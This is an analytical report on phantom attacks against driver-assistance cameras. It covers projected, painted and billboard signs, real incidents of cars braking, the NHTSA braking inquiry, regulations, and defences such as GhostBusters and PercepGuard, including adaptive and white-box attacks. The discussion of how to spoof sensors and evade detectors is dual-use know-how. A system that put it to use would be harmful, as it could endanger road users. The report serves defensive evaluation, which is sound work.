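If a car reads a false speed limit and then a real one before passing either, the result depends on whether the later reading replaces the earlier one. Wang and colleagues raise this question for attacks that change how a car reads a sign, but leave it for future work. Their results also do not extend to phantom pedestrians, because it makes sense to remember the position of a fixed sign but not that of a person who may have walked away a minute later.

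### How well the results transfer to production cars

*PHANTOM*, the December 2025 simulation, tested perspective-dependent road paintings that stayed in place. They began to fool four detectors consistently at a distance of about 6 to 8 m. The study counted false detections in individual frames and, in a separate traffic simulation, assumed that braking would occur, so it did not show that a driving system would brake.

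Simulators and small vehicles let researchers repeat a run from the same starting point and record every value between the camera and the wheels, which manufacturers do not normally let outsiders do in a production car. However, the test scenes are simpler than real roads. Daylight can wash out a projection but not a simulated painting, and the X3 drove under artificial light that the team kept within 5% of a constant level. Headlights, wet asphalt and changes in camera exposure as the car moves would also affect how an outdoor projection appears in the camera image.

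At 1.5 metres per second and 30 frames a second, the small vehicle moves 5 cm between frames, while a car at 60 km/h moves 11 times as far. The slower vehicle's camera captures the false lines in more frames, which helps the attack, but the vehicle also has more frames in which to correct its steering. Above 3 metres per second, the X3's normal steering became so unsteady that the researchers had trouble identifying the effects of an attack.

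Software is probably the biggest difference. The small vehicle had a single camera and nothing to check the model's choice, so its results may overstate what would happen in a car with more checks. Results from a fuller research system can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers attacked a prediction network that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on lane information. An attack can therefore work against a detector, tracker and predictor that researchers have connected themselves, but fail in Apollo because that predictor isn't running.

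For that reason, the road tests in which a Tesla slowed for a projected person and followed projected lines are still more direct evidence that phantoms can affect a production car. The small-vehicle runs also show how much the results vary, which those demonstrations do not. Even in steady light and from a fixed start, the standard deviation of the steering error was nearly half its mean, so a single video of a car following false lines gives little idea of how far the car would usually drift.

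## Observations from ordinary roads: adverts, painted walls and unexplained braking

Production cars have also reacted to false signs on public roads when nobody was trying to deceive them. These accidental phantoms are useful evidence because no researcher picked the road, the light or the position of the picture. But most accounts come from drivers' videos and news stories about them, which rarely include the software version or how often the car passed the same spot without reacting.

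### Pictures and lights that cars misread

In April 2021 Andy Weedman, a Tesla Model 3 owner, posted a picture of a stretch of road with no stop sign where his car "kept slamming on the brakes". *Tesla 自動駕駛無故自動煞停讓人怕爆* reproduces the post, in which he wrote that he noticed a billboard only after a few drives. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses and included a picture of a stop sign. Weedman then filmed the car stopping for the billboard.

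The case resembles the Ben-Gurion group's television test, but the billboard stood beside the road, so the car was not stopping for a solid object in its path. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the car always came to a full stop in the same place. A wrong entry in the car's map could have the same effect, and nobody covered the billboard and tried again. However, it would be quite a coincidence for a map error to fall beside a picture of a stop sign.

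The best-known case is weaker evidence. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) records that a Tesla slowed and stopped for a restaurant sign, but The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) points out that the story came from the restaurant chain's own advertising campaign. The timing is plausible, since Tesla had added stop-sign recognition about two months earlier. If the story is true, the Tesla mistook a roundish logo for an octagonal sign, so it was less strict about outlines than the Mobileye 630 PRO.

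Owners have also reported Teslas mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light and the sun for a red one. One video in the AI Incident Database's report shows a Tesla misreading traffic lights carried on a lorry. None of these cases involved a picture. The lights on the lorry were real, three-dimensional objects, so only a check of their setting, not a test for flatness, could have rejected them.

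Manufacturers other than Tesla are also affected. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* describes a Li Auto L9, a large Chinese SUV, whose automatic emergency braking reacted to a vehicle pictured on a billboard. This is closer to a phantom pedestrian than to a false sign, because the system mistook the picture for an obstacle. Li Auto has sold the L9 with and without lidar, so unless the version is known, the case is weak evidence on whether lidar would have prevented the error.

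These cases show which errors can happen but not how often, because people post videos of cars braking for billboards but rarely of cars driving past them.

### A speed limit hidden in print

The lottery advert in *bAdvertisement*, described earlier, was a deliberate version of the same error. The researchers changed its 35 to 30 because the Mobileye 630 PRO does not recognise a limit of 35. The device's other false reading, of the unaltered 50, was an accidental phantom that they found while preparing an attack.

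They also ran research detectors on photographs of ordinary adverts. One labelled people on a billboard as pedestrians, and another did the same with people pictured on a bus. Cars pass adverts like these every day, mostly without braking, probably because the pictured people are not in the car's path and the planner does not need to react even if the detector is wrong. Position does not help rule out a fake speed-limit sign in this way, because real ones also stand beside the road.

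The researchers argue that a printing house's computers are easier to break into than a digital billboard, because earlier work on phantoms had made the risk to billboards better known. This is a guess, as they printed the altered advert themselves and did not test the security of either. The paper also lists stop signs, no-entry signs and pictures of obstacles as ways to cause collisions or divert traffic, but the demonstration covered only speed limits and used a device that cannot brake.

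A printed phantom stays in place, so if many drivers reported a false speed limit behind the same bus, an investigator could take down the advert and examine it.

### Walls painted to look like roads

In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot at a wall painted to look like the road behind it. George (2025) reported in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* that the Tesla went through the wall, while a Lexus test vehicle with lidar stopped. Rober's car treated a solid wall as the open road pictured on it, which is the opposite of reacting to a phantom, as the Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian did.

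Hawkins (2025), in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, sorted through the many objections to the video. Rober used Autopilot rather than Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The published video and the raw footage he released later show him switching Autopilot on at different speeds, 39 and 42 mph, which suggests more than one take. Luminar, the lidar company that supplied the Lexus, promoted the video, although Rober said nobody had paid him. Tesla Oracle, a site sympathetic to Tesla, adds in *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) that he did not give the car's hardware or software version.

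Other critics noted that Autopilot switched itself off just before the impact. In a post quoted by The Express Tribune, Rober said it switched off 17 frames before the car hit the wall and that he was not touching the pedals. If the footage ran at 30 frames a second, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds, during which a car at 42 mph (68 km/h) travels about 11 m. Even hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would need 22 m to stop the car. The car was therefore already too close to the wall to stop in time when Autopilot switched off, so the switch-off does not explain the crash.

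A better objection is that Autopilot was activated late. The raw footage shows that it was on for only a few seconds, and it might have needed a moment to process the scene. But at that speed the car travels 56 m in three seconds, more than twice its stopping distance. Emergency braking should also have been active throughout, since Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model Y cars keep it on whether or not Autopilot is in use. If Rober's car worked the same way, both Autopilot and emergency braking failed to detect the wall.

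Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the test later that month with FSD switched on and better records of what he was driving:

| Test | Vehicle and hardware | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y, hardware not stated | Autopilot, version not stated | Hit the wall |
| Paul | Model Y, Hardware 3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Driver had to brake in every run |
| Paul | Cybertruck, Hardware 4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped by itself in every run |

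Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, noted that a newer version, 12.6, already existed for the older hardware but thought it unlikely to change the result. Paul says the Model Y registered the wall only when it was almost touching it (Tangermann, *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*). Carscoops suggests that the ultrasonic parking sensors, rather than the cameras, may have detected it by then. Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* describes a comparison between two Model Ys, but the other accounts agree that the second vehicle was a Cybertruck.

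Paul changed almost everything at once. The Cybertruck has a newer computer and software, sharper cameras, and a taller body, so its cameras see the wall from a different height. He also propped his wall against a truck, which may have left clues at the edges. The results show that one newer Tesla could stop for this wall, but not which change made it stop.

### What the wall says about depth from cameras

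A moving camera can in principle tell a painted road from a real one, because near things shift in the picture faster than distant ones. Suppose a point appears *x* pixels from the spot the car is heading towards. If the point is *D* metres ahead and the car travels at *v* metres per second, it moves outwards at

*x* × *v* ÷ *D* pixels per second.

Seen from a car travelling at 18.8 metres per second (42 mph), a hill that appears 200 pixels from that spot moves about 2 pixels a second if it is real and 2 km away. If it is painted on a wall 50 m ahead, it moves 75 pixels a second, or 2.5 pixels between frames at 30 frames a second, which software can easily measure. The older Model Y therefore had this information, at least where the wall had enough detail to follow, but its software either did not use it or gave more weight to how the scene looked.

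Judging distance by appearance leads to other errors too. The Drive's *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* reports that Teslas stopped at different distances from stop signs depending on the size of the sign. This would happen if the camera system assumed that all stop signs were the same size. American stop signs are commonly 30 or 36 inches wide. A car that treated a 36-inch sign as a 30-inch one would estimate that it was 5 m away when it was 6 m away, and would stop a metre early.

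The Cybertruck's success at the painted wall does not prove that newer Teslas resist phantoms. It may have stopped because it estimates depth better, which would also help it ignore phantoms, or because it brakes more readily for anything odd, which would make it more likely to brake for them. Projecting a pedestrian in front of the same Cybertruck would have distinguished between the two explanations.

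Rober's comparison also does not show what radar would have added. His wall was made of polystyrene foam, which reflects very little radar, so a car with radar might have hit it as well. The truck behind Paul's wall would have been much easier for radar to detect.

### The US inquiry into unexpected braking

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" when a car slows for no visible reason. Most such events have no known connection with pictures. On 16 February 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened inquiry PE22-002 into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Its opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), reported 354 complaints in nine months and estimated that 416,000 vehicles were affected.

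NHTSA (2022) had 758 complaints by 4 May, when it wrote to Tesla for information. More had arrived in the 11 weeks since the inquiry opened than in the nine months before, probably because news of the inquiry prompted owners to report. NHTSA's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), confirms that complaints rose around the time of the inquiry's opening, a related recall and media coverage. It gives the number of complaints at the opening as 314 and does not explain why this differs from the earlier figure of 354.

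NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then it covered 695,000 vehicles and 1,182 complaints to the agency. Tesla's records contained 25,731 reports, and removing duplicates left a combined total of about 25,900. Drivers typically said their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions. New incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

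The agency said it closed the case partly because the demonstrated hazard was low, and that closing it did not rule out a defect. Incidents fell after two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the braking. Some of the decline may have other causes, since owners get used to a fault or stop reporting it, and cars pass to people who do not use the feature.

These figures give a rough idea of the danger from a brief phantom that causes similar braking. If all 25,900 reports were separate events and any collision would have come to light, the absence of collisions is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1 in 8,600 events. However, an attacker could make a collision more likely by choosing dense traffic and using a phantom stop sign that brings the car to a halt.

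### The removal of radar

Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America in May 2021. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that version 9 of the FSD test software, released that July, also stopped using radar. In the closing report, NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the change to cameras alone.

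That wording is cautious, and the evidence linking false braking to the removal of radar is mainly timing. The inquiry covered only two model years, so it did not compare these cars with a large group of older ones that kept their radar. Tesla was also changing its software in the same months. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, argued in June 2021 that radar itself caused some false braking, for example when a car passed under a bridge. Both claims could be true if removing radar stopped one kind of false braking and relying on cameras alone caused another.

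The Model X in the Ben-Gurion group's pedestrian test slowed for the projection even though it had radar, so removing radar may have reduced protection against phantoms less than it seems.

### Why complaints cannot reveal an attack

A driver who complains of unexpected braking reports that the car slowed on a clear road. A split-second phantom, a shadow or a map error would all produce the same report. Many of the complaints describe sunny conditions with shadows on the road, where a portable projector would be nearly useless. The cars also slowed without stopping, whereas a car reacting to a phantom stop sign should have stopped. Most of the complaints are therefore very unlikely to involve projected phantoms, but if five of the 25,900 reports did, the published totals would not show it.

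Weedman found his billboard because the car braked in the same place every time, so he could go back and look. A regulator with the location of every event could search for similar clusters and then examine the cars' video, but the closing report gives no breakdown by location. Such a search would catch a lasting sign much more easily than one shown to a single car on one evening.

### The record of real attacks

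No phantom attack on traffic appears to have been publicly confirmed as of October 2026. The Ben-Gurion group reported none in 2020, and the known cases since then are accidents, tests or demonstrations.

The lack of known attacks is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if people are likely to recognise them. If each attack had a 10% chance of being recognised and made public, having no known attacks would be compatible with up to about 28 actual attacks, by the 5% rule used earlier. With a 1% chance, it would be compatible with nearly 300. The real chance is unknown. A dashcam might record a false sign that appears for half a second, or about 15 frames at 30 frames a second, but somebody would have to save the footage and suspect that it showed something unusual. Lens injection would be even harder to recognise, because nothing would appear in the scene for another camera to record.

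There are also reasons to think attacks really are rare. Most people have no motive, and someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler and more reliable means. A phantom affects only certain cars with certain features switched on, and the attacker cannot be sure any particular car will respond.

Criminals have already taken control of digital billboards, one step in the billboard version of the attack. In September 2019, according to local police, two people broke into the building that housed the controls of a digital billboard beside Interstate 75 in Auburn Hills, Michigan, and showed pornography to passing drivers. In Jakarta in 2016, police arrested a man for doing the same thing remotely. They said he had found the login details displayed on the billboard. Neither case involved driver assistance, but the intruders in both cases could have shown a stop sign instead. They were easy to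 discover because they wanted people to see the result. Someone who inserted half a second of a road sign into an advert might attract no complaints.

### What the rules require of manufacturers

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the places that apply it, which include the European Union and Japan but not the United States. A manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them, monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Every assessment must cover the threats listed in an annex, which include false messages, such as forged satellite positioning signals, and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. Pictures shown to a camera are not on the list, but the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk.

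It is debatable whether a projected sign counts as a cyber threat under the regulation, which defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A phantom reaches those components through a camera that is working normally. A manufacturer could argue, as Mobileye did about the drone test, that the device simply read a sign and the vehicle was not attacked. However, the rule probably covers deliberate false input to a sensor, since its annex already covers forged positioning signals, which also arrive through a working receiver.

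The regulation also requires vehicles to support forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. That analysis could make phantoms easier to count if manufacturers kept the camera frames from before each unexplained braking. The regulation does not require them to keep those frames, and network traffic records would not show a phantom.

ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, sets out how to assess such a risk. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible routes, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. One method bases feasibility on the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. An ordinary phantom would rate as fairly feasible on most of these, because it needs no knowledge of the model and only modest equipment. The standard does not prescribe a technical remedy. After the assessment,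 a manufacturer may reduce the risk, or accept it and record the reasons.

Accidental phantoms come under a different standard, ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. A school-bus billboard that makes a car brake is a clear example. Manufacturers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test the system against them and show that the remaining risk is reasonable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it would not cover the same stop sign on the same billboard if a hacker had put it there.

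The division makes some sense, because engineers can estimate from road data how often accidents happen, while an attacker chooses the worst moment. But the car makes the same error in both cases, so a manufacturer that fixed it under ISO 21448 would also remove part of the opportunity for attack. Both ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Neither these standards nor Regulation 155 includes a test in which a car must ignore a projected or displayed object.

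## Tests of a detector that checks light, context, surface and depth

The Ben-Gurion group designed GhostBusters to help cars distinguish projected road signs from real ones. The software checks each sign after the object detector has found it. Nassi and colleagues reported in 2020 that it caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false positives. It needs only a camera, so it could also protect a car without radar or lidar.

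The researchers began by comparing hundreds of pictures of phantoms with pictures of real objects. They found seven properties that might separate the two: size, viewing angle, focus, context (the surroundings), surface, light and depth. The first version of the detector, which Nassi and colleagues described in January 2020, used context, surface and reflected light. The group added depth later that year and left out size, viewing angle and focus. Size is difficult to measure visually because it takes several cameras that face the same way, according to the group's patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023).

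### How GhostBusters works

The object detector first draws a box around a sign. GhostBusters uses that box to make four pictures, each 128 pixels square, and passes each to its own neural network. The patent application describes the steps for a 1920 × 1080 camera frame.

For the context picture, the software cuts out the area around the sign, about a ninth of the frame, and shrinks it. It then hides the sign by blacking out a box of 45 × 45 pixels in the middle, so the network has to use the surroundings alone to classify whether a sign belongs there.

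The surface picture is a close crop of the sign in full colour. It can show patterns that a painted metal sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves.

The light picture starts from the same crop but keeps only one number for each pixel, the largest of its red, green and blue values:

*L* = max(*R*, *G*, *B*).

The software makes the depth picture from two consecutive frames. A standard method called optical flow estimates how far each part of the image has moved between them, *u* pixels across and *w* pixels down. The software converts the direction of movement into a colour and the distance, √(*u*² + *w*²), into brightness. It scales the brightness from black for the slowest part to fully bright for the fastest, so the depth picture shows relative movement, not absolute speed.

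Each of the four networks can classify a sign as real or phantom by itself. GhostBusters joins the numbers from the layer just before each network's answer into one list and gives it to a fifth network, the combiner, which makes the decision. These numbers hold more detail than four yes-or-no answers, which could form only 16 combinations, so the combiner can learn, for example, that a slightly odd surface matters more when the surroundings are odd too.

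The group calls this design a committee of experts, and chose it because brightness is such an obvious clue that a single network might rely on it almost entirely, then fail on a phantom of normal brightness. The networks together have about a million adjustable parameters, compared with 138 million in VGG19, an older image-recognition network.

### A sign projected on leaves

In the *bAdvertisement* tests, the Mobileye 630 PRO accepted signs projected onto a tree. Suppose a car with GhostBusters approaches such a sign at night at 40 km/h. The sign shows a speed limit in dark digits on a white disc with a red ring. The pixel values and distances below are illustrative.

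The context picture provides only weak evidence of a phantom. It shows foliage around a black square, with no visible post below the square. But real signs often stand in front of trees, and a post would be hard to see at this resolution. The picture is five times narrower than the area it came from, so a post 3 pixels wide in the camera frame covers less than one pixel.

The surface picture is much more useful because it shows leaf edges and dark gaps across the white disc and the digits, and ordinary signs have no such marks.

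In the light picture, a real sign under headlights would look fairly even. Its red ring might have the values (200, 30, 30) and its white face (200, 200, 200). The largest value in both is 200, so the ring blends into the face. Leaves reflect little red light, so on the tree the white area might come out as (90, 140, 60) and the ring as (60, 15, 10). The light picture would then show a patchy disc with a value of about 140 and a dark ring of about 60.

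The depth check uses how far points move between frames. If a real sign is 20 m ahead and a wall is 40 m ahead, the formula used earlier for the painted wall gives the movement of each at 30 frames a second. A point on the sign 200 pixels from the spot the car is heading towards moves 3.7 pixels between frames, and a point on the wall in the same part of the picture moves 1.9 pixels. The real sign therefore stands out as a bright disc against a darker background. The projected sign has no such outline because its light falls on the leaves and moves with them. The flow varies unevenly across the tree, since some leaves are nearer than others.

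With one weak clue and three stronger ones, the combiner should classify this sign as a phantom. Many cases are less clear, and the group reports that at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others on 90% of samples. In one example from the patent application, the light network classified a phantom sign as real, but the surface network and the combiner correctly classified it as a phantom.

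### The training and test images

The researchers used a dashcam to record real signs while driving through a city at night, then recorded phantoms of 40 types of sign projected onto nine surfaces. An existing sign detector found and cropped the signs in both sets of video. The researchers used 20,432 of the images (80%) for training and kept the other 5,108 for testing.

The context network used a separate set of 20,658 road images with the centre blacked out, hiding a sign in some and a place without one in the others. It therefore learned where signs usually stand rather than what a phantom looks like. Random places without a sign include the sky and the middle of the road, which are easy to rule out. An attacker would probably choose a more plausible place, such as a wall beside a junction.

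According to *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, the test set included phantoms on some surfaces absent from the training set. This is a useful precaution, because a network could otherwise memorise nine walls and trees. But the paper gives no separate result for the new surfaces, so the average could hide a lower success rate on them.

It is also unclear how the researchers divided the video frames between training and testing. A car films the same sign many times as it approaches, so a random split would put almost identical pictures of that sign in both sets. That would make the task easier than recognising signs on a new street.

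### What each clue contributed

Overall, GhostBusters achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of more than 0.99. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen phantom a higher phantom score than a randomly chosen real sign, and guessing would give 0.5. The version with three clues had already reached 0.99.

In use, the software needs a threshold above which it rejects a sign. For each combination of networks, the researchers set the threshold so that no real sign in the test set exceeded it, then counted the phantoms that did. The patent application gives these results:

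| Pictures used | Phantoms caught with no false positives |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Context and light | 22.1% |
| Context and depth | 72.5% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Context, surface and depth | 98.7% |
| Context, light and depth | 98.7% |
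| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| One ordinary network | 90.6% |

The table leaves out light alone because the application misprints that figure.

The group concludes that each clue contributes, with a few exceptions, but those exceptions are large. Surface alone caught 79.6% of phantoms, while surface and light together caught none. Probably one real sign in the test set received an extremely high phantom score from that pair, since adding light information is unlikely to have made the surface information worthless. To avoid rejecting that sign, the researchers would have had to raise the threshold above the score of every phantom. A single unusual image can therefore make a good result useless, so small differences in the table mean little.

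This also applies to the gap between using only surface and depth (99.0%) and using all four clues (99.4%). If half of the test images were phantoms, the gap is about ten images, which could all come from one drive past one wall. A manufacturer with little computing power to spare might reasonably try the surface and depth networks before running all four.

Adding depth raised the success rate of every combination the group tried it with. This is surprising because real signs are also flat, and the researchers name signs as the exception to their argument that depth exposes a projection. Depth probably helps because the depth picture also covers the area around the sign. A real sign usually stands in front of its background and appears to move differently from it, as in the example above, while a projected sign moves with the wall it is on.

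The depth results may be too good because of how the group filmed its phantoms. It advises anyone who repeats the work to mount the projector on the roof of the car that is filming, because the phantom then stays in the same part of the picture and is easy to label. But real signs drift outwards in the picture as the car approaches. A network trained on such recordings could learn to identify phantoms by their lack of movement in the frame, which would not help against a drone, a billboard or a projector at the roadside. The group does not specify whether it collected its own phantoms this way.

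The comparison with one ordinary network is also uncertain. The group has published two figures for that network, 97.6% and the 90.6% in the table. GhostBusters missed 0.6% of phantoms, about a quarter as many as the ordinary network by the first figure and a sixteenth by the second. The ordinary network also appears to have received only the crop of the sign, without its surroundings or movement, so its lower score may reflect missing information rather than the lack of a committee. Giving a single network all four pictures would have been a fairer test.

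### How many phantoms would still succeed

The group also tried GhostBusters with seven publicly available sign detectors. Without it, phantoms fooled the detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. The group reports in one place that GhostBusters cut this rate to 0.01%, and in another that the average was less than 1%.

"Under 1%" is safer to use than 0.01% because it fits the other results better. A phantom has to fool the sign detector and then get past GhostBusters, which misses 0.6% of phantoms at the strict threshold. The weakest detector is fooled by 99.7% of phantoms, so the combined rate is 0.997 × 0.006, or about 0.6%. For the strongest detector, it is about 0.5%. A rate of 0.01% would be one phantom in 10,000, which is less than one image in a test set of 5,108. The researchers also tested a standard threshold of 0.5, which doesn't guarantee zero false positives. The 0.01% may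 be an average at that threshold, or a proportion of 0.01 (1%) with a percent sign added by mistake.

### What "no false positives" means on the road

The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the test images' scores, so the test was guaranteed to show no false positives. They measured how many phantoms the detector could still catch at that threshold. A stricter test would set the threshold on one group of images and count the errors on another.

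The test still puts a limit on the likely error rate. Suppose *n* independent images of real signs all fall below the threshold. The 5% rule used earlier then gives an upper limit of about

3 ÷ *n*

on the share of new real signs that the detector would reject. The same limit holds when the threshold sits right at the highest score among those *n* signs. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the limit would be 3 ÷ 5,108, or one real sign in about 1,700. Some of the images were phantoms, so the true limit is weaker. If half were real, it is one in 850.

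A car might pass 500 signs in a long day of city driving. At one error in 1,700, it would reject a real sign about twice a week, and a million such cars would reject about 290,000 a day. These are upper limits. The actual rate could be far lower, but the test is too small to show this. To support a rate below one in a million, the group would need to test about three million independent real signs without an error.

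The images were probably not independent, which weakens the limit further. If each sign appeared in 60 frames, or two seconds of video, the 25,540 images in both sets would contain only about 430 different signs and phantoms. If the detector tends to classify all the frames of a sign correctly or all of them incorrectly, the number of signs matters more than the number of frames. With 430 real signs, the limit is one in about 140, or three to four wrongly rejected signs in the same day of driving.

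How much an error matters depends on what the car does next. A missing speed limit on the display is a nuisance, but a car that ignores a real stop sign could enter a junction without slowing. In their patent application, Nassi and colleagues warn that even a small false positive rate could make the detector impractical, and they accept that keeping the rate low will let more phantoms through.

They also suggest two ways to reduce the damage. A car could run the check only when a detection calls for urgent action, so there would be fewer chances for error. Or GhostBusters could give the planner a probability instead of a verdict, to combine with other information. For instance, the car might slow gently and alert the driver when a stop sign looks doubtful. The group did not test either idea in a moving car.

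Another option is to reject a sign only after several frames have failed the check. This would remove random errors but not those with a lasting cause, such as stickers on a real sign, which make it look odd in every frame.

### Conditions outside the test

All the recordings of real signs came from night driving, when projections work best, but a car would also need protection from phantoms on bright billboards by day. False positives could be a bigger problem in daylight, because sun shining through a tree casts leaf-shaped shadows on real signs, which may then look much like signs projected on leaves.

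All the phantoms in the test were projections, so GhostBusters has no published result for the stop sign in an advert that halted the group's Tesla. The surface network would receive a smooth picture, with no bricks or leaves. The context network would receive an advert with a black box in it, which should look wrong, but context was the least effective of the three single clues in the table.

A screen of the right size on a post beside the road would be harder still to detect. Its location, smooth surface and movement against the background would all match those of a real sign. Only the light check might catch it, and an attacker can adjust the screen's brightness. The researchers argue that when a phantom fools one network, another tends to catch it, because a smooth wall is rarely a sensible place for a sign. This argument works for projections but not for this screen. However, the attacker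 would have to visit the site and leave equipment behind, which removes much of the appeal of using phantoms.

One possible remedy, described in the patent application, is to shine a light on the object. Real road signs have a coating that reflects headlight beams back towards the car, so they would brighten sharply under a flash, unlike most screens. The tested version of GhostBusters does not include this check.

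A detector that has learned to treat glowing signs as phantoms might also reject real ones. Many motorways have electronic speed-limit signs, which produce their own light, as a phantom on a billboard does. The researchers do not report results for these signs separately.

Optical flow compares two frames, so it gives no sensible reading for the first frame in which a phantom appears. But at 30 frames a second, even a phantom lasting 125 milliseconds, the shorter of the durations measured earlier, appears in three or four frames. A stationary car is more of a problem. When it waits at a junction, nothing in the scene shifts, and the depth picture contains little except noise stretched to full brightness.

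GhostBusters was also trained only on signs. The patent application claims the method for pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights, and the researchers argue that a flat picture of a solid object would show no depth in the optical flow. This seems plausible for a person projected on the road, since the picture would move exactly as the asphalt does. But the context network would have to learn where people can be, which is almost anywhere. Mistaking a real person for a phantom would also be much more dangerous, because the car would disregard someone in its path.

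### An attacker who knows the detector

A white-box attacker could try to compute a pattern that fools both the object detector and GhostBusters. The researchers tested this with eight published methods for computing such patterns. They found that, under attack, the committee was more accurate than the individual networks by an average of more than 50%. They do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement.

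Part of their explanation is that an attacker controls the projected picture but not the wall, the headlights or the way the scene shifts as the car moves. A pattern that corrects the surface's appearance would therefore have to keep working as the light changes and the car moves.

This is a good reason to expect attacks to be difficult, but the group describes only how the committee remains correct when an attacker fools one of its four networks. A determined attacker would compute a pattern against the combiner's final decision, taking all four networks into account, and the published result leaves this important case open. The SLAP study found that defences can fail against attacks designed to account for them. The group also did not project its computed patterns onto a real surface, so the experiments do not show how strong the physical protection is.

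### Speed

GhostBusters took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a powerful desktop graphics card. A car at 60 km/h travels 2 cm in that time. The average comes from processing 100 batches of 500 signs, so it reflects how many signs the card can handle per second (about 838), not how long a single sign would take. It is also unclear whether the time includes preparing the pictures, such as computing optical flow, which can take longer than running a small network. Even a delay ten times as long would be short compared with the hundreds of milliseconds the Tesla needed to accept a phantom.

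### Later detectors

*EyeDAS* (2022), a follow-up to GhostBusters that shares some of its researchers, addresses cases that GhostBusters did not test. It uses one camera to tell flat objects from three-dimensional ones, so it can distinguish a picture of a car in an advert from a real car. A Li Auto L9 confused the two when it braked for a billboard. EyeDAS uses few-shot learning, which needs only a small number of training examples, whereas GhostBusters needed more than 20,000 images. The paper reports that EyeDAS works on different types of object and carries over from one city to another. The GhostBusters patent application mentions driving in only one city.

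The two methods complement each other. A flatness test can expose a picture of a car, but every real road sign would also fail it, so *EyeDAS* cannot replace GhostBusters for signs. Its results also cannot confirm the 99.4% figure, because they come from a different test on different objects.

Two 2024 papers on other phantom detectors, PhaDe and DeGhost, cite the 2020 conference paper by Nassi and colleagues, according to its publisher's page. GhostBuster, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2025, has a similar name but defends against flickering light on real signs rather than against phantoms.

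No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the GhostBusters test on its own recordings, so the 99.4% result covers only one group's projections, filmed at night, with a threshold fitted to the test images. The most useful repeat would fix the threshold in advance and run the detector on ordinary dashcam video from other cities, by day and by night. It could begin without phantoms, because the largest uncertainty is how many real signs the detector would reject.

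## Tests of other checks: movement, additional sensors, maps and signed signs

GhostBusters relies mostly on a sign's appearance, which an attacker can make more convincing with a smoother surface or a better screen. Other checks use evidence that is harder to fake with a picture, such as how an object moves over several seconds or its distance measured by lidar. Researchers have tested some of these checks and only proposed others.

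### Comparing movement with the label

A person's detection box usually behaves differently from a car's. It is taller than it is wide, and it tends to drift towards the edge of the picture as the car passes. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, published in 2023, used such differences to build a check called PercepGuard. For each frame, the tracker supplies four numbers,

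*b* = (*x*, *y*, *h*, *w*),

which are the position of the box's centre and its height and width. A small recurrent network, which updates a running summary as each new box arrives, works out what kind of object would move like this. If its answer differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It uses no pixels, so it does not matter whether a sticker, a screen or a projector caused the false label.

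The group trained the network on five kinds of object in BDD100K, a public collection of American driving videos. On normal test videos, it raised a false alarm for 5% of objects. They then computed patterns that made YOLOv3 label cars as people. Some of these attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew about PercepGuard and also tried to give the box a person's shape and movement.

| Attack | Information PercepGuard used | Attacks caught |
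|---|---|---|
| Not adaptive, any patch size | Boxes | 99.6–100% |
| Adaptive, small patch | Boxes | 98.7% |
| Adaptive, large patch | Boxes | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, light over more than half the picture | Boxes | 42.4% |
| Adaptive, large patch | Boxes and speeds | 99.4% |
| The same, with false speedometer readings | Boxes and speeds | 85.3% |
| The same, with false speedometer and lidar readings | Boxes and speeds | 72.7% |
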